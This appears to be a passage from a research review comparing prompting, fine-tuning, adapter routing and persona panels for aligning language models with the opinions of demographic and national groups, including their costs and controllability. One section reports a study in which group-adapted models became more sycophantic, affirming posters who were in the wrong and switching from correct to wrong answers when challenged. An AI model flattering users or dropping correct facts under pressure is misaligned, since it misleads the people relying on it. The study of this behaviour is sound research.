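They interpret Bielik's improvement as evidence that the adapter learned how these Americans answer surveys in general. But both adapters may have mainly taught the models to give higher numbers. Bielik's answers rose for all three countries, and Qwen's rose for older Chinese men, even though it had trained on Chinese answers and 52% of Chinese respondents chose 1. The study can't separate the two explanations with only one test question. A question on which Americans tend to give lower numbers than Chinese respondents would help.

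Loading Bielik's adapter only for American users would avoid the damage to Chinese groups. But among the twelve American groups the adapter didn't target, results improved for six and got worse for six, so an adapter trained on a few groups may not suit others even in the same country.

### Routing people to shared adapters

Training a separate adapter for each group keeps conflicting preferences separate, but each adapter learns only from its own group's data, which may be too little. Pooling all the groups' data solves that problem, but a model that can't distinguish the groups will learn an average of their preferences, which may not represent any of them.

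*CUMA* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this mean collapse and offers a proof that pooled training causes it, but the proof assumes that the model's answers cluster around a single point. Collapse isn't inevitable, because a language model can favour several different answers and read a description of the person in its prompt.

Their method, CuMA, trains eight adapters together and lets a router choose among them:

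1. Write the person's profile as a sentence, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand".
2. Convert the sentence into a list of numbers, $e_d$, with a separate model whose weights stay fixed. Similar people get similar numbers.
3. Join $e_d$ to the current activation $h$ and compute a score for each adapter, $s = W_r[h \oplus e_d]$, where $W_r$ contains the router's trained weights.
4. Keep the two adapters with the highest scores and turn those scores into weights $g_i$ that add up to 1.
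5. Add the weighted adapters to the base model's output: $h' = W_0 h + \sum_i g_i B_i A_i h$.

If the two highest-scoring adapters score 2.0 and 1.0, they get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Groups with opposed views can have different adapters, while groups that mostly agree can share adapters that learn from all their data. The choice also depends on the text, so the model may use different adapters for the same person's questions about religion and politics.

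Sun and colleagues compared CuMA with other ways of training on pooled data. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on a benchmark built from the WVS, where a model predicts a person's answer from their profile. The last column is a Wasserstein distance, so lower is better.

| Method | Share of weights trained | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LoRA adapter | 0.37% | 34.3% | 0.254 |
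| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 45.3% | 0.221 |
| Several adapters, routed by text only | 2.31% | 46.5% | 0.235 |
| CuMA at rank 8 | 1.53% | 48.9% | 0.190 |
| CuMA at rank 64 | 4.15% | 50.5% | 0.187 |

CuMA trains more weights than the single adapter, which could explain part of its lead over that method. It can't explain why the rank 8 version beats full fine-tuning and the text-only router, since both train more weights. Removing the profile from the router's input also lowered accuracy on another model, Qwen3-8B, from 50.6% to 47.1%. The profile therefore helps, although most of CuMA's advantage over a single adapter remains without it.

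CuMA also reached 48.1% accuracy on profiles it hadn't seen in training, compared with 36.2% for the best alternative. This suggests that a small group can benefit from the data of similar people. The result is weaker evidence about countries with no training data, because Sun and colleagues held out profiles rather than whole countries. The method also requires information about the user, which they acknowledge may be missing, wrong or private.

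### Learning a new group from a few answers

Group Preference Optimization addresses the shortage of data more directly. Zhao and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and train a separate, smaller module to predict a group's preferences from a few examples. The base model first converts each question and possible answer into a list of numbers, $x_i$, and the survey supplies the share of the group that chose it, $y_i$. For each training group, the method randomly divides the questions in two. The module sees the shares for the first $m$ items and learns to predict the rest by raising

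$$\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_{1:n},\, y_{1:m})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the module's weights. Repeating this with many groups teaches it how answers to different questions tend to go together. If groups that put duty to parents first also tend to oppose moving a parent into a care home, the module can apply that pattern to a new group. The developer supplies a few of the group's answers, and the module predicts the others without further training.

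The developer can then use the module's predictions as a reward, either to choose among drafts, which is an inference-time method, or to train the language model, which is fine-tuning.

In tests on 22 American demographic groups and 14 countries, the module beat the best competing methods by an average of 7.1% and 8.4% respectively. The competing methods included fine-tuning a separate model for each group and training a separate reward model for each group. The language models used, Alpaca 7B and Llama 2 13B, are now old, but the advantage of learning from other groups doesn't obviously depend on them. The tests measured how well the module predicted the share of a group choosing each answer on multiple-choice surveys, so they don't show whether a language model guided by it would write answers that group members recognise as their own. A group whose combination of views is unlike any training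 group's would also be harder to predict from a few answers.

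## Which approach comes closer to what group members say?

When researchers ask prompted and fine-tuned models the same questions, the fine-tuned models usually match a group's answers better. But in most of these experiments, the fine-tuned model gets hundreds or thousands of training examples, while the prompted model gets little more than the group's name. The results show that the extra data can help, but they don't show that fine-tuning is the best way to use it.

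### A label against thousands of examples

In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, to 13 American groups such as Republicans, women and people who have never married. They made three versions of each model for each group, using a prompt for the first, supervised fine-tuning for the second and direct preference optimisation (DPO) for the third.

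The questions and human answers came from OpinionQA. Another language model rewrote each question as a message that someone might send to a chatbot, then wrote replies arguing for each possible answer. Zhao and colleagues kept 265 questions for testing. They trained on those of the other 1,065 where the groups' most common answers differed. In each training pair, the preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer and the rejected reply for another. Supervised training used only the preferred replies, while DPO used both.

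The table covers test questions where the most common answer differs between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. It shows how often a model prefers a group's answer after being adapted to that group and after being adapted to a different group.

| Version | Adapted to this group | Adapted to another group |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 37.7% | 30.3% |
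| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% |

DPO raised the match with the model's own group by 11.5 percentage points, while the match with other groups (last column) fell slightly. The models therefore learned something specific to each group, because training that only made them favour generally popular answers would have raised both. But they still favoured a different answer from their group's on most of these questions. Across all 265 test questions, the average match was 40% for the base models, 41% with the prompt, 45% after supervised training and 47% after DPO.

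The prompt used in the comparison was weak because it gave one fact about the user, such as "Political leaning: Republican", and didn't ask the model to answer as a Republican would. Wedgwood and colleagues found that asking a model to predict people's answers worked best for three of their four models, while describing the user had weaker or less stable effects. A better instruction might therefore have narrowed the gap.

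Training also used far more evidence, from 13,500 pairs per group (for men and women) to 28,170 (for Democrats and Republicans), while the prompt contained only a label. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the prompt as a minimal baseline rather than a rival method. Their comparison of the two training methods is fairer because both used the same pairs. DPO improved the match more than supervised training did in 83% of the 52 combinations of model and group.

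### Unequal gains and changes in sycophancy

DPO improved the average match for every group, but not equally. The match rose from 40% to 53% for Democrats and from 35% to 42% for Republicans. This widened the gap between the parties from 5 to 11 points, although both had the same number of training pairs on the same questions. The match rose 9 points for women and 3 for men. For men, the one-line prompt did as well as DPO in two of the four models. People who had never married gained more than people with partners, but the differences by education and income were too small to separate from chance.

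Zhao and colleagues didn't test the causes. The base models' answers may already have been closer to left-wing American opinion, so training on Republican answers had to shift them further. Groups may also differ in how much their members agree, and a group's most common answer is probably harder to learn if only 35% of members chose it than if 80% did.

The study also measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or candour. In the factual tests, a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer with "Are you sure?". In the social tests, the models replied to 200 posts from the AmITheAsshole forum whose posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Another model rated how much each reply affirmed the poster, accepted the poster's account and avoided judging them plainly. The test prompts named no group and the fine-tuned versions had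 no persona prompt, so any change in their behaviour came from training.

DPO on Democrats' answers made replies more affirming in three of the four models, while DPO on Republicans' answers made them less affirming in all four. The difference was about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. When challenged, the Democratic versions also switched from a correct answer to a wrong one less often. For Llama-3.1-8B, this happened on 18.5% of questions with the Democratic version and 25.3% with the Republican version.

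The Democratic versions affirmed authors more but accepted their accounts less, and these changes would partly cancel out in a single, averaged sycophancy score. Across all methods, averaging hid between 50% and 70% of the change.

Supervised training had larger side effects on style than DPO. It made replies blunter in all 52 versions, by more than a point out of five. It could also make models easier to mislead. In OLMo-3-7B, misleading suggestions from users lowered accuracy by 11.9 percentage points after supervised training, 4.2 after DPO and 3.4 with the prompt. In Llama, the three drops were within a percentage point of each other. The prompt changed most measures of sycophancy about as much as DPO did, but barely improved the match with the group.

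Some of these changes may reflect moral views more than sycophancy. In one post, an employee left work for five hours while a 92-year-old grandmother was in hospital, and the supervisor later objected to the length of the employee's lunch break. The Democratic version of OLMo defended the employee and blamed the employer, while the Republican version upheld workplace rules. The most similar training question asked whether people had cut their working hours to balance work and family. The most common answer was yes among Democrats and no among Republicans. If each version learned a general attitude to work and family from such answers, the two would judge the post differently without flattering anyone. A developer might welcome that, but would have no reason to want a model that abandons correct facts more easily.

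Each adapter came from a single training run, so some of the differences between groups may be due to random variation in training. The pattern for political groups is the most reliable, because much of it recurred in all four models. It may not hold for larger models or for groups outside the United States.

### Training on the share of every answer

Keeping only the most common answer discards the disagreement within a group. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, instead trained models on the full distribution of answers. For a question $q$ and group $g$, the loss is

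$$L = \sum_a H(a \mid q,g)\,\log\frac{H(a \mid q,g)}{P(a \mid q,g)}$$

where $H$ is the share of people who chose answer $a$ and $P$ is the model's probability for it. If 65% of a group say the daughter should go abroad and 35% say she should stay, a model that splits its answers 90 to 10 has a loss of 0.23, and one that splits them 65 to 35 has a loss of zero. Training on answers sampled in those proportions has the same target, but this version uses the shares directly.

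The SubPOP dataset has 3,229 training questions from Pew surveys, with answers from 22 American groups. Fine-tuning on it trains one adapter for all the groups and teaches the model to make better use of the group name in the prompt, so it is not per-group fine-tuning in the strict sense.

The test used OpinionQA questions on topics that the training surveys didn't cover. The table gives the Wasserstein distance from people's answers, where lower is better. The label prompt is the best of three wordings, and the example prompt adds the group's answers to the five most similar training questions.

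| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label prompt | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| Label and five examples | 0.186 | 0.175 | 0.174 | 0.166 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |

Giving every option the same probability would produce a distance of 0.178, and a fresh sample of the same people would produce about 0.031. Suh and colleagues report an improvement of 32% to 46% over the best alternative, but the distances in the table give 32% to 40%. The gain was similar on 133 questions from another survey, the General Social Survey, where training cut Llama-3-70B's distance from 0.160 to 0.096.

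Part of the gain came from better use of the label. After training, Llama-2-7B's prediction for one level of education was closest to the answers of people with that level or a similar one. Before training, changing the label had no such effect. Fine-tuning closed 47% of the gap between the label prompt and a fresh sample of people for the 22 training groups, and 45% for age groups, which the model hadn't trained on.

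These results are stronger evidence for training than the one-line prompt's poor performance, because one of the prompts included real answers from the group. But that prompt included only five answers, and Suh and colleagues acknowledge that the required output format may have hurt its results. The models are also old. Given a label, Llama-2-7B did hardly better than assigning every option equal probability. The strongest model, Llama-3-70B, gained the least from training, 0.044 compared with 0.067 for Llama-2-7B. A current model may gain even less, although four models are too few to establish a trend.

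The choice of measure can also change which method looks better. Modular Pluralism, which combines comments from several community models, got a group's most common answer wrong 55.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for a label prompt. But its distance from the group's full distribution of answers was 0.285, which was larger than for any of the prompts.

### Giving both versions the same prompt

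da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, kept the prompt the same and changed only the weights. They took six open models with 2 to 31 billion parameters and trained one adapter for Germany and one for Mexico on each. The training data paired World Values Survey (WVS) questions, and paraphrases of them, with each country's typical answers. The original and fine-tuned models then received the same descriptions of people by country, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and answered four new questions about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust.

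Their main score combines three measures, each from 0 to 1:

$$\text{fidelity} = (\text{accuracy} \times \text{variation} \times \text{structure})^{1/3}$$

Accuracy measures how close the model's answers are to each group's. Variation compares how much the groups differ in the model's answers with how much they differ in people's. Structure measures whether the groups that resemble each other in the model's answers also do so in people's. If old and young Mexicans disagree about religion while men and women mostly agree, a model that reverses this pattern can have the right amount of variation but no structure. Because the measures are multiplied, a low score on one lowers fidelity even when the others are high. An accuracy of 0.83, a variation of 0.80 and a structure of 0.06 give a fidelity of only 0.34.

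The models' median accuracy was 0.83 and their median structure was 0.06. But da Silva and colleagues found that a rule that always predicts the average of all groups' answers, whatever the group, was at least as accurate as the model in 157 of 164 tests.

Fine-tuning brought no consistent improvement. Training for Germany raised fidelity in 21 of 48 comparisons and lowered it in 23, and training for Mexico raised it in 19 and lowered it in 23. The Mexican adapters moved models closer to Mexico's average answers, by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, but reduced fidelity to the differences among Mexicans by 0.010. When the models wrote full answers, the German adapters moved them away from the German average.

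A likely reason is that the training answers described whole countries, so they didn't show how older Mexicans differ from younger ones. The result is good evidence against using this recipe to represent groups within a country, but weak evidence against training in general. On one 2-billion-parameter model, training on countries' full distributions of answers preserved more variation and structure. SubPOP-style training on the same model used answers from separate groups but still left structure weak. da Silva and colleagues caution that these last comparisons weren't controlled, because the training sets also differed in other ways.

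Two other papers use WVS answers and held-out questions to compare persona prompts with fine-tuning. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that survey fine-tuning erases differences between cultures, and *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) describes a trade-off between cultural alignment and diversity.

### Comparing models with new answers from people

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, collected a new human reference dataset, Re3Culture, instead of reusing a survey. It covers more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants completed two value questionnaires, then chose realistic questions on topics such as family and work. For each question, they ranked the relevant values and wrote an answer, once from their own perspective and once based on what they thought their community expected.

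The study compared three kinds of models with these people. Nine were general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and five came from developers focused on Japan, South Korea or Southeast Asia. The other 22 were fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-27B. Each had an adapter for one of the four countries, trained on one of six datasets of survey answers, generated text or highly rated replies. The models answered without a persona, as a voice for the culture's widely shared values, or as a person with a particular demographic profile.

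On a questionnaire about ten broad values, such as security and tradition, persona prompts brought the answers of all three kinds of models, including fine-tuned ones, closer to people's answers. This suggests that developers can usefully combine prompting with fine-tuning. But even with a persona prompt, the models' answers were much further from those of the full national sample than the answers of random subsets of its participants were. The models' answers were also nearly always closer to what participants thought their community valued than to what participants valued themselves.

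The study can't show how much fine-tuning helped, because its list of models doesn't include Qwen3.5-27B without an adapter. The adapters were also trained on little data compared with the American experiments. Those trained on the WVS had 222 to 258 examples per country, and the largest dataset had 2,060.

Persona prompts helped less reliably on the realistic questions, where they didn't consistently bring the models' value rankings closer to people's. One reason may be that people's general values are a poor guide to what they put first in a particular case. A participant's questionnaire answers predicted which of two kinds of values they would rank higher in a concrete situation only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People gave more weight to conformity than to independence on questions about law and justice, but did the opposite on personal life choices. A close match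 on general survey questions is therefore only weak evidence that a model would judge a real dilemma as the group does.

A model can also match a group's verdict but give the wrong reasons for it. A Chinese participant and a Singaporean participant both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation. The Singaporean was concerned with accuracy, while the Chinese participant emphasised public safety and social order. A model could give the answer they both chose but justify it with reasons that only one of them would recognise.

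In Re3Culture, Yao and colleagues examined PRISM, an existing collection of conversations in which people chose between replies and explained their choices. Even in conversations about values or controversial topics, only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. A model trained on such choices may mainly learn what people find helpful. The pairs in the sycophancy study largely avoid this problem because they come from survey answers.

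### What a fair test would hold equal

A fair test of the two approaches would keep five things the same:

- **Base model.** Both methods should start from the same weights, because models differ in how well they match a group before any adjustment.
- **Group data.** Both should have access to the same answers from group members. The inference-time method could use them as examples, written values or a reward model.
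- **Compute.** The total should include training, tuning and answering a stated number of questions. Otherwise, one method could win by writing 64 drafts or by training for much longer.
- **Held-out questions.** Neither method should use the test answers to choose a prompt, a steering strength or a training setting.
- **Human reference.** Both should aim at the same people and the same target. A method that predicts the majority's answer can lose if the score measures the full distribution.

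None of the four main studies meets all of these conditions.

| Study | Same base model | Group data for prompting and for training | Same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | A label; at least 13,500 pairs | No |
| Suh and colleagues | Yes | Up to five answers; 3,229 questions | No |
| da Silva and colleagues | Yes | A description; a country's typical answers | No |
| Yao and colleagues | No | A description; up to 2,060 examples | No |

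All four studies compare both approaches with the same people, and the first three test them on questions outside the training data. Yao and colleagues' questionnaires were also new to the fine-tuned models, but one of the training datasets, CAReDiO, was a source of candidate questions for the realistic part of the study.

Prompts can draw on more data. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) used software to optimise a prompt on survey data from some countries, then tested it on others. The optimised prompt could improve the average match with the survey data, though it still failed for some countries. It would compete with fine-tuning better than a one-line label would.

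Two earlier experiments give some indication of how the result might change under fairer conditions. In Hosseini and colleagues' experiment, selecting among drafts beat fine-tuning with the same preference model, though selection used more computing per reply and the test didn't involve groups. The module in Group Preference Optimization beat per-group fine-tuning, partly because it had learned from other groups. Per-group fine-tuning may therefore lose its lead when a group has supplied only a few answers.

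The simplest way to fill this gap in the evidence would be to repeat the sycophancy study with a stronger prompt. For each test question, the prompt would include group members' answers to the most relevant training questions and ask the model what members would say. If DPO still came closer to the group's answers when both methods used the same training answers and a similar amount of computing, that would be much better evidence for changing the weights.

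## What does each approach cost as groups and queries multiply?

Fine-tuning a model for each group is expensive at the start, but the model is cheap to run afterwards. An inference-time method may cost almost nothing to set up, but some make every answer several times as expensive. Which approach is cheaper depends on how many groups the developer serves and how often each group uses the model.

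### Four kinds of cost

| Cost | Recurs for each group | Recurs for each query | Recurs for each new base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting group data | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Training | Yes, with per-group fine-tuning | No | Yes |
| Answering queries | No | Yes | No |
| Checking results with group members | Yes | No | Yes |

When developers switch to a new base model, they can reuse survey answers as long as people's opinions haven't changed. They have to retrain adapters, because an adapter fits only the weights it was trained with. They also have to recompute steering vectors, because the new model has different activations. Prompts and reward models work on text, so they carry over more easily, but developers still have to check the results because the new model may respond differently.

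The work needed to check the results depends on the kind of pluralism sought. For distributional pluralism, Wu and Bodhwani advise checking how survey researchers chose respondents, worded questions and weighted answers. For Overton pluralism, someone has to record which people proposed each view and which found it defensible. A language model could judge the results more cheaply, but Wu and Bodhwani recommend validating its judgments against human assessments, particularly for perspectives the model may represent poorly.

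### When training pays for itself

Let $c$ be the cost of a plain query, $m$ the factor by which an inference-time method multiplies it, and $F$ the extra fixed cost of fine-tuning for one group. After $q$ queries from that group, the inference-time method has cost $mcq$ and fine-tuning has cost $F + cq$. Training is therefore cheaper once

$$q > \frac{F}{(m-1)\,c}$$

$F$ includes only costs that the inference-time method avoids, so it excludes the cost of survey answers and checks if both methods need the same ones.

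Suppose training costs $5,000 more per group and a plain query costs $0.001. The inference-time method is a persona panel, which combines a model's answers to several persona prompts for one group and multiplies the cost of a query by 3.6. The break-even point is then about 1.9 million queries per group. These prices are invented, but they show how much the result depends on the method:

| Inference-time method | Multiplier | Break-even queries per group |
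|---|---|---|
| Short persona prompt | 1.05 (assumed) | 100 million |
| Persona panel for half of the queries | 2.3 | 3.8 million |
| Persona panel for every query | 3.6 | 1.9 million |
| Best of 64 drafts, ignoring scoring | 64 | 79,000 |

If 100 groups each sent 100,000 queries, training an adapter for every group would cost $500,000, while the panel would add $26,000 to the cost of plain queries. If one group sent five million queries, the panel would add $13,000 for that group, and a $5,000 adapter would be cheaper. A developer could train adapters for the few largest groups and use inference-time methods for the rest.

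Inference-time methods have an advantage when the base model is updated often. If the developer replaces the base model every six months, an adapter has to recover its cost in that time, which in the example requires about 10,500 queries a day from one group.

### What a persona panel costs

The multiplier of 3.6 comes from DISCA, a persona panel developed by Dao-Sy and colleagues. For each country, DISCA uses World Values Survey (WVS) data to write four persona prompts, one each for young, middle-aged and older adults and one for the country as a whole. DISCA prompts the model with each dilemma under each persona and without one, with the answer options in both orders, for ten prompts in total. It averages the personas' logit gaps, makes a small adjustment, and then moves the result towards a running average of its earlier decisions for that country.

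On Phi-4 and one H100 graphics card, DISCA took 0.083 to 0.086 seconds per dilemma, 3.57 to 3.72 times as long as plain decoding, which took 0.023 seconds. The ratio is below ten because the card processes DISCA's ten prompts together in two batches. On a server with little spare capacity, the extra prompts would displace other users' requests, and the slowdown could be greater.

With that extra time, DISCA lowered Phi-4's average misalignment score (MIS) over 20 countries from 0.454 to 0.346. Dividing the model's logit gaps by eight, without a panel, achieved about two thirds of that improvement, although a developer would need some human answers to choose a good divisor.

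A larger panel brings diminishing returns. If each persona's error is independent and has variance $\tau^2$, the average of $N$ personas has variance $\tau^2/N$, so adding a fifth persona lowers the variance by only $\tau^2/20$. In a test on the United States, Vietnam and Germany, increasing the panel from two personas to six raised the time per dilemma from 0.072 to 0.105 seconds. Four personas gave the lowest MIS, 0.405, compared with 0.425 for two and 0.418 for six. These differences are small, and three countries are too few to show that four personas is generally best.

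DISCA can also save time by sending only uncertain questions to the panel. Dao-Sy and colleagues tested this on 1,321 questions about 38 countries from NormAd, the collection of everyday social situations. Qwen2.5-7B first answered every question without a persona. The system then sent the panel the questions on which the model was most uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its answer probabilities.

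| Share sent to the panel | Share of the panel's improvement kept | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 92.6% | Not timed |
| 50% | 100% | 45.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

This result is promising for social norms, but the method, like entropy-based steering, skips dilemmas where the model is confident in its default answer. The test also ranked all the questions together, whereas a live service would have to set an uncertainty threshold in advance.

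The timings apply to questions with fixed answer options. To choose between written replies, DISCA needs several drafts and has to score each one under every persona. One test used five drafts, so a multiplier of 3.6 is probably too low for written replies.

### Sharing one base model between many adapters

Storing a full model for every group quickly becomes impractical. If a base model takes up $S_b$ of storage and an adapter takes up $S_a$, $N$ full models need $N S_b$, while one shared base with $N$ adapters needs only $S_b + N S_a$. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) gives an example of 2 GB adapters, each about 1% of the model's size. At that size, 500 adapters need 1 TB, while 500 full models would need about 100 TB.

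A terabyte is still far more than one graphics card can hold. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) keeps the adapters in the server's main memory and copies to the card only those that current requests need. While the card processes one batch, the system checks the queue and loads adapters for the next.

A server handles many requests much more efficiently in one batch than one at a time. If the developer merges each adapter into its own copy of the base model, requests from different groups can't share a batch. S-LoRA keeps the adapters separate, so it can compute the base model's part, $W_0x$, for all requests together and then add each group's $BAx$.

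The table gives the number of requests per second for Llama-7B with rank 8 adapters on one A100 card with 80 GB of memory.

| Adapters | S-LoRA | Merged copies | Switching adapters between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 7.99 | Out of memory | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.64 | Out of memory | Not tested |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | Out of memory | Not tested |

S-LoRA's speed fell by only 5% between five adapters and 2,000, because a batch never uses more adapters than it has requests. The drop was 10% when the adapters had mixed ranks of up to 64. The last column overstates how much switching adapters slows serving, because its figures come from a library without S-LoRA's other improvements. In a more direct comparison, merging was faster than S-LoRA's approach with one adapter but slower with more than two.

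The model and card are old, but current systems use the same basic design, so adding groups is unlikely to make adapters too expensive to run. Each new group still adds training and checking costs.

An adapter also slows each query. *EpiLoRA* (Tran and Yu, 2026) measured the delay for Qwen3-8B with one rank 64 adapter and one request at a time. The adapter added 16% to the response time when the base model's weights were stored as 16-bit numbers, 26% with 8-bit and 43% with 4-bit. Shorter numbers speed up the base model but hardly change the time the adapter's calculations take, so the adapter accounts for a larger share of the total.

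Including this in the break-even rule changes $m-1$ to $m-a$, where $a$ is the adapter's own multiplier. If cost rises in proportion to response time, an $a$ of 1.26 raises the break-even point from 1.9 million queries to 2.1 million.

Merging a single adapter into the base model avoids the delay, as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains. But with 8-bit or 4-bit weights, rounding can erase small changes. This could be a problem for a group whose views differ only slightly from the model's default.

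EpiLoRA keeps the adapter separate and runs part of the adapter's calculation at the same time as the base model's. For models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on recent Nvidia cards, this cut the time per token by 12% to 24% compared with the fastest settings of vLLM, a serving system.

Some kinds of adapter need less storage than LoRA. *Scute* (2026) describes VeRA, in which all adapters share the same two random matrices and each learns only two short lists of numbers per layer. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, VeRA at rank 256 learns 4,352 numbers, compared with 65,536 for LoRA at rank 8.

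### Training a model to need fewer drafts

A developer can also train one model for all groups so that inference-time methods need less work per query. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, do this for best-of-n selection. Their training objective is

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim T_i[\pi]}\big[r_i(y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

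where $r_i$ is group $i$'s reward, $w_i$ is its weight, and $T_i[\pi]$ is the distribution of replies after that group's reward model has chosen among the drafts. Ordinary training rewards the model for its average draft. This objective rewards it for the draft that each group would select.

Takakura and colleagues illustrate the difference with replies on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose 0 means the daughter should take the job abroad and 1 means she should stay with her mother. For a reply $y$, one group's reward is $1-y^2$, highest at 0, and the other's is $1-(1-y)^2$, highest at 1. With no KL penalty, ordinary training on the average reward produces a model that always replies 0.5, and each group gets a reward of 0.75. If each group instead picks whichever of two drafts is closer to its view, the best model spreads its replies evenly from 0 to 1, and each group's reward averages 0.83. With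 more drafts, the best model writes more replies near the two ends.

In a test with Mistral 7B, one reward favoured replies of 50 tokens and the other favoured replies of 150. Ordinary training produced replies of medium length, while the new method produced both short and long ones. In another test, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, the method improved the available trade-offs when a reward model selected from four drafts, but not when there was only one draft.

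The tests didn't use the preferences of real groups, and two rewards are far fewer than a service for many countries would need. A model that has to cover hundreds of views with four drafts will probably leave some out. Each group still needs its own reward model, unless users choose among the drafts themselves.

The training cost is easier to justify because all groups share it. At $0.001 per draft, training that cost $20,000 and reduced the number of drafts per query from 16 to 4 would pay for itself after about 1.7 million queries across all groups. Adapters largely solve the problem of storing a separate model for each preference, which Takakura and colleagues argue can be impractical.

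### Too few people in each group

A lack of data may limit both approaches before computing does. DISCA can use the WVS for about 66 countries and territories. For a country with too little survey data, such as Saudi Arabia, researchers can write DISCA's personas by hand from the literature on the region, though none of the 20 countries in its main test needed this.

Missing survey data may have contributed to one of DISCA's failures. On MENAValues, a test of values in the Middle East and North Africa, naming the country in the prompt or averaging the personas' answers worked better than DISCA. Half of the countries in that test had no individual survey data of their own. The test also covers topics further from those in the WVS, so missing data may not be the only cause.

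Dividing countries into smaller groups makes the shortage much worse. Five traits with four levels each, such as age band, education, income, religion and region, produce $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations. A national survey of 1,000 people would average about one person per combination, and many combinations would have none.

For a simple random sample of $n$ people, the standard error of a share $p$ is

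$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 65% of people choose an answer, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 people and 8.7 points with 30. A five-point margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level requires about 350 people. Reaching that precision for all 1,024 groups would take about 358,000 people in a single country.

A developer can put any of the 1,024 descriptions in a prompt at almost no cost, and the model will answer. But without answers from the people described, the developer can't tell whether the model's answer is right. A developer training an adapter would notice the missing answers earlier, because there would be no examples to train on.

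Statistical models can estimate a small group's answers partly from those of similar groups. Wu and Bodhwani accept such pooling if researchers state its assumptions, and they recommend testing whether finer divisions add information. CuMA and Group Preference Optimization also need less data from each group because they learn from several groups at once.

### What access each method needs

The cheapest method on paper may be unavailable if the company that runs the model doesn't provide the necessary access.

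| Access to the model | Methods | Typical group data |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Persona prompts, value profiles, examples, best-of-n | From a group's name to members' answers or ratings |
| Logits | DISCA, token-level guidance | Survey data or a reward model |
| Activations | Steering vectors | Pairs of contrasting answers |
| Weights | Per-group adapters, inference-aware meta-alignment | Answers, comparisons or reward models |

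Methods in the same row also need different amounts of access to the model. DISCA only needs to read the scores of the answer options, while token-level guidance must change the probabilities each time the model writes a token. After inference-aware meta-alignment, the developer needs only the model's drafts and a way to select among them.

A developer can sometimes train an adapter without holding the model's weights. Tran and Yu note that several services now train adapters for many users on shared base models. The developer then doesn't need to own graphics cards, but can only use the base models that the service supports.

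Without access to logits, a developer could run DISCA by sampling answers repeatedly and counting how often each option appears, as Dao-Sy and colleagues suggest. With 100 samples for each of the ten prompts, one dilemma would take 1,000 calls, and each estimated probability could still have a standard error of up to five percentage points. At the prices in the earlier example, training an adapter would be cheaper than this sampling after about 5,000 queries.

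## How precisely can each approach be controlled?

A method can bring a model closer to a group's answers on average and still be hard to control. Precise control would pass four tests:

1. A stronger setting moves the answer further, by a predictable amount.
2. Behaviour unrelated to the target stays the same.
3. The developer can aim at several targets at once.
4. The change lasts as long as the developer intends, and the developer can undo it.

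### Changing the strength

Decoding with a reward has the most predictable strength setting. In the reward-weighted formula, an answer's logit rises by $r/\beta$, so equal increases in $1/\beta$ raise it by equal amounts. Suppose the base model outputs "stay" with probability 0.3, and a group's reward model gives "stay" a reward of 1 and "go" a reward of 0. As $1/\beta$ rises from 0 to 4 in steps of 1, the probability of "stay" goes from 0.30 to 0.54, 0.76, 0.90 and 0.96. The increases get smaller, but the developer can calculate each one in advance. Token-level methods only approximate the formula, so their effects are harder to predict.

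A prompt has no numerical setting for how strongly a model expresses a value. A developer can write "slightly traditional" or "40% utilitarian", but the model has to interpret the words, and Yuan and colleagues found that the result can be far from the requested mixture. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to express values at specified intensities. The models responded asymmetrically, so a developer can't assume that asking for less of a value will reverse the effect of asking for more.

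Measuring intensity is also difficult. When several models rated the same texts from −10 to 10, they disagreed in 48% of cases about whether a text supported or opposed a value. Ranking texts against each other reduced disagreement to 29%, so the *VALUEFLOW* evaluation ranks each reply against reference texts.

Activation steering does have a numerical strength, but *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the usual way of choosing it as ad hoc tuning. Too little steering changes nothing useful, and too much damages the text. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, make the setting more consistent by moving every activation to the same position along a direction:

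$$h' = h + (\alpha - u \cdot h)\,u$$

Here $u$ is a direction of length 1 and $\alpha$ is the chosen position along it. If $u$ is (1, 0) and $\alpha$ is 3, the activations (2, 1) and (−1, 1) both become (3, 1). In Qwen2.5-7B, this method shifted the balance between conflicting values either way, but the replies became less coherent at stronger settings.

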